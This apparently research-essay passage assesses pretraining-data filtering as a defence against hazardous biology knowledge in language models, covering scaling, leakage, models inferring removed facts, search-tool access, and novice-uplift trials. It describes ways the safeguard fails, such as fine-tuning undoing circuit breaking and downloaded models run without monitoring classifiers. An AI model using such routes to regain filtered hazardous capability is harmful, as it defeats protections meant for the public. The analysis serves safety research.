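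For single facts, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) offers a better experimental design. It followed the same 300 facts through nine runs at each of three model sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters. Following individual facts would also show whether a model tends to learn them together. The experimenter could then set tasks that need five, ten or 20 of the planted facts and compare the success rate with *p*^*k*. Each fact should be tested with several forms of question, and the main test should come at the end of training, because Gottesman and colleagues found that their largest model learned the highest percentage of facts in its last 20,000 steps.

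Gaber and colleagues report 24 GPU-hours for a run with 360 million parameters and 12,000 to 15,000 for one with 7 billion. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a run with 1.4 billion parameters should take roughly 360 GPU-hours. Five runs at each of three residues for each of the two smaller sizes, and two at each residue for the largest, would take about 78,000 to 96,000 GPU-hours in total, with more than nine-tenths of that going to the largest models.

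Suppose the experiment measured the threshold to within a factor of 1.5 at both 360 million and 7 billion parameters. The size exponent would then be known to about ±0.2, and extrapolating from 7 billion to 36 billion parameters would add only about a 1.4-fold error. The experimenter should publish the predicted threshold for the 36-billion-parameter model before training it. A single training run at that size would take 300,000 to 400,000 GPU-hours. If some facts were planted above the predicted threshold and others below it, the run could show whether the scaling rule holds at that size.

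## Why the estimates may not hold for larger models and real hazards

The worked estimate came from small models, harmless facts and multiple-choice questions, but a developer would have to apply it to a much larger model, a dangerous subject and users with search tools. Each of these differences could make the estimate wrong, and a stricter filter would compensate for only some of the errors.

### Two ways to extend the scaling trend

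Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, a pattern they call "U-shaped" scaling. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to its prompt.

Their result for document filtering shows how far apart the two possibilities are. At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown was about 30, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. Training a model 100 times larger on 100 times as much text takes 10,000 times as much compute. The table shows three ways the slowdown could change over that increase in compute. The first row assumes it grows with the square root of compute.

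| Trend beyond 1.8 billion parameters | Slowdown at 180 billion | Unfiltered model with the same loss on medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 3,000 | 3.3 billion parameters |
| Stops growing | 30 | 33 billion parameters |
| Reverses | 3 | 104 billion parameters |

Even in the first row, the filtered model ends up matching an unfiltered model ten times larger than the one it matched before.

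Some evidence makes a reversal plausible. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) found that when compute is plentiful but text is limited, large models trained for long enough benefit from documents usually considered junk, even ones whose words are in random order. Such models may also learn more from a stray paragraph than small models would. But Mohri measured the general benefit of adding a lot of poor text, not whether models learned a single rare fact.

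*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives an example of leakage in a language model built to know nothing after 1930. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of older English text that a classifier had filtered for anachronisms. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The two versions may have trained on different text, and nobody has measured how much modern text got through, so this isn't a controlled comparison of sizes. The knowledge was also patchy. In one published answer, the model named Roosevelt and three of his laws but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933.

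Levine and colleagues also found leakage from text-recognition models, which sometimes insert modern facts when they transcribe old scans. A developer who uses a model trained on unfiltered data to clean or rewrite training text could reintroduce the removed material in the same way.

Pretraining data may also be harder to filter for larger models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained, and they point out that this gap becomes harder to find as models grow. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. The filter could then miss a larger share of the hazardous data, and the larger model may need less of that data to acquire the capability.

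Researchers would have to train filtered and unfiltered models well beyond 7 billion parameters, as Rathi and Radford recommend, to tell the extrapolations apart. If the filtered models' loss starts to fall more steeply with compute than the unfiltered models', the trend has reversed. An early reversal might not show up in average loss, because a model could learn a few crucial facts without predicting medical text much better overall. The test should therefore include questions about specific facts that appear only in the residue.

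The experiment should also include a model trained on none of the target text, which is possible when the facts are invented. A better filter would help if a large model learns the subject only when some target text gets through. If it learns the subject anyway, the model must be working it out from permitted text.

### Inferring what the filter removed

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can infer a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between well-known cities and five hidden places with names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. They left out any known city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden place and added noise to the distances. The models then answered questions about the hidden places, such as which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without seeing distances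 in the prompt or writing out their reasoning. The models did consistently better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

Other models in the same study learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or worked out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions.

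The models also needed a lot of evidence. Exact distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a place on a map, but each model trained on about 5,000 distances per place. Their fine-tuning data contained only these distances, whereas clues to a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts, without letting the models write out the steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. If this carries over to pretraining, a model would more easily combine a fact from a missed document with common science than with a fact from another missed document.

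*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that GPT-4o could use facts from earlier training to infer the source of text it saw later, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

By early 2026, models had become better at combining facts they had already learned. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly without first writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. These scores probably understate what such models can infer in normal use, where they can usually write out each step and build on it. But the models had already learned every fact they needed, so the test doesn't show that they could discover a missing one.

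Historical models come closer to testing discovery, because the knowledge they lack is absent from most of their training data. Levine and colleagues tested theirs on programming problems, with a few examples of Python code in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the 13-billion-parameter model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the web did far better, but the historical models improved slowly and steadily with scale.

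Michael Hla's model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a similar test in physics. Hla took a model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and trained it further to explain observations that contradict 19th-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on an evaluation of these problems. The score is hard to interpret as evidence of unaided discovery because reinforcement learning rewards better explanations, which gives the model some information about what the right ones look like.

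Both historical models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what the leading models could reconstruct. *Reconstruction* (2026) offers a way to test stronger models. It gives a model the titles and abstracts of earlier papers that a study cited, hides the study, and checks whether the model can propose the study's central idea. The benchmark can't rule out that a model saw the study in pretraining, so it separates studies published before the model's knowledge cutoff from later ones. A filtering experiment could use the same design in a harmless field by removing the studies from the pretraining data and leaving in the papers they cite.

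Related evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several facts often recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge more easily than direct questions did, apparently because related knowledge remained in the model. Filtering may do better because it prevents much of that related knowledge from forming. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that permitted data can support a harmful task even after complete filtering.

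### When the model can look things up

Filtered models can use facts in their prompts, so a search tool can supply much of what training withheld. Let *p* be the chance that a model learned a fact in training, and *r* the chance that it can infer the fact or look it up. If the two are independent, the chance that the fact is available when the model needs it is:

1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to a task that needs 20 independent facts. It compares a model that has an 80% chance of knowing each fact with a model that knows none because the filter caught everything.

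| Chance of inferring or finding each fact | All 20 available, 80% learned | All 20 available, none learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 67% | 12% |
| 95% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |

Of these cases, filtering makes the largest difference when the model can infer or find most, but not nearly all, of the facts. When it can infer or find 99% of them, even a perfect filter lowers the chance only from 96% to 82%, and it hardly matters whether the filter misses 2% or 0.1%. The calculation is rough because the facts that are hardest to find online are probably also rare in training data, so an unfiltered model may not know them either.

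O'Brien and colleagues replied in 2025 that users with a search tool can find the text without the model. But a model might also combine that text with other sources or detect when a plan has gone wrong.

Kyle O'Brien has since come to doubt the reply, writing in autumn 2026 that it relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. O'Brien can write code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. These agents help by doing the work, whether or not they know anything O'Brien couldn't look up.

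The amount of hazardous material that can be tolerated in the pretraining data also depends on who controls the search tool. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict what the tool returns and monitor its use. Once anyone can download the model, users can connect it to any source they like.

### From test answers to laboratory work

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. One group could use the internet without AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the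 safety classifiers turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

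The trial used unfiltered models, which probably gave these users only modest help, and filtering couldn't have removed more help than that. A lack of knowledge may not have been the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

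The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and newer models, better tools or more practised users could change the result. An expert who already has the practical skills might need only a few facts, so a knowledge test may be a better guide to how much a model would help them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied how much models help novices with tasks on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, usually one each. This design tests whether a novice can get a correct answer from a model and recognize it, but not whether they could do the work in a lab.

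### What uncertainty factors could rest on

Toxicologists usually divide a dose from an animal study by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A lower limit of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats would become 0.5 milligrams per kilogram in people. A developer adjusting an exposure estimate in the same way would need factors for model size, for the difference between the proxy and the hazard, and for elicitation (how well the test draws out what a model knows). Toxicologists can check their factors against chemicals that have been studied in both animals and people, but there is no such record for training data.

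A fixed factor for model size would soon be out of date. Dividing the tolerable frequency by 10 covers only about a sevenfold increase in model size at the exponent used in the worked estimate, 1.152. At the extreme exponents of 0.35 and 3.2, it covers increases of about 700-fold and twofold, respectively. It makes more sense to account for size with a scaling formula and reserve the uncertainty factor for errors in the exponent.

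Researchers could estimate a proxy factor by measuring the benchmark dose in several harmless fields with the same models and the same kind of test. If the doses for ten fields all fell within a factor of three of the median, that would give some support for a proxy factor of three. The relearning counts range from 0.10 million to more than 305 million tokens, which suggests a much larger spread, but those experiments also used different models and tests.

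Laboratory trials can't yet provide this factor because they compare people with and without AI, rather than people using models with different amounts of exposure. A suitable trial would give each group a model whose pretraining data had been filtered to a different degree. If 6% of people succeeded with one model and 12% with another, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

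To estimate the factor for elicitation, researchers could plant facts at different doses and compare ordinary questions with the strongest available methods for drawing out knowledge. If reaching the benchmark response took 300 exposures with ordinary questions and 30 with the strongest method, the factor would be 10. O'Brien and colleagues tried several methods on their filtered models, including prompts with 16 solved questions and direct changes to the model's activations. Changing the activations was surprisingly effective when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden, so the factor would depend on the test. It would also be a minimum, since someone may later find a better method.

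If all three factors were 10, their product would be 1,000. In the running example, the permitted miss rate would then fall from 2% to 0.002%, or two of the 100,000 target documents. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 150,000 test documents without a miss, which is more than the number of target documents in the corpus before filtering.

Multiplying worst cases may be too strict. Suppose the three corrections are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with equal chances of being above or below 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10. Their product then has a 5% chance of exceeding about 54. Dividing by 54 gives a miss rate of 0.037%, which would take about 8,100 test documents to demonstrate. That is difficult but possible. However, nobody has measured these distributions, and a developer who chose 10 because toxicologists use it would lack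 the evidence that supports it in toxicology.

Dividing the permitted residue by 1,000, or by any other factor, doesn't remove the risk that a model will work out a fact from permitted text or find it online.

### Filtering as one layer of protection

Filtering could fail in some of these ways and still be useful alongside other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute to run their classifier. They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Models with both safeguards resisted prompts with solved questions, and changes to their internal activations, better than models with filtering alone.

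Rathi and Radford think filtering would help even if the scaling trend reversed. A model that learned little about a subject in training would have to reason about it at length to answer a dangerous question. A classifier monitoring the model would then have much more text in which to recognize the subject, and would be harder to trick. This argument applies only where the developer runs the classifier, because someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier.

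O'Brien's later assessment is mainly about downloadable models. O'Brien still thinks filtering is useful because it prevents a model from learning the filtered material, but worries that companies are treating it as a complete solution. Anyone with the model can fine-tune it on the missing subject or put the relevant text in its prompt. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and now thinks the original study was too optimistic.

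The original study acknowledged that someone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. It described good training text as harder to get than extra steps, citing as evidence the more than $200,000 spent making the WMDP datasets and tests. O'Brien now wants developers of downloadable models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it in a prompt. O'Brien considers this an unsolved scientific problem that more filtering won't fix.
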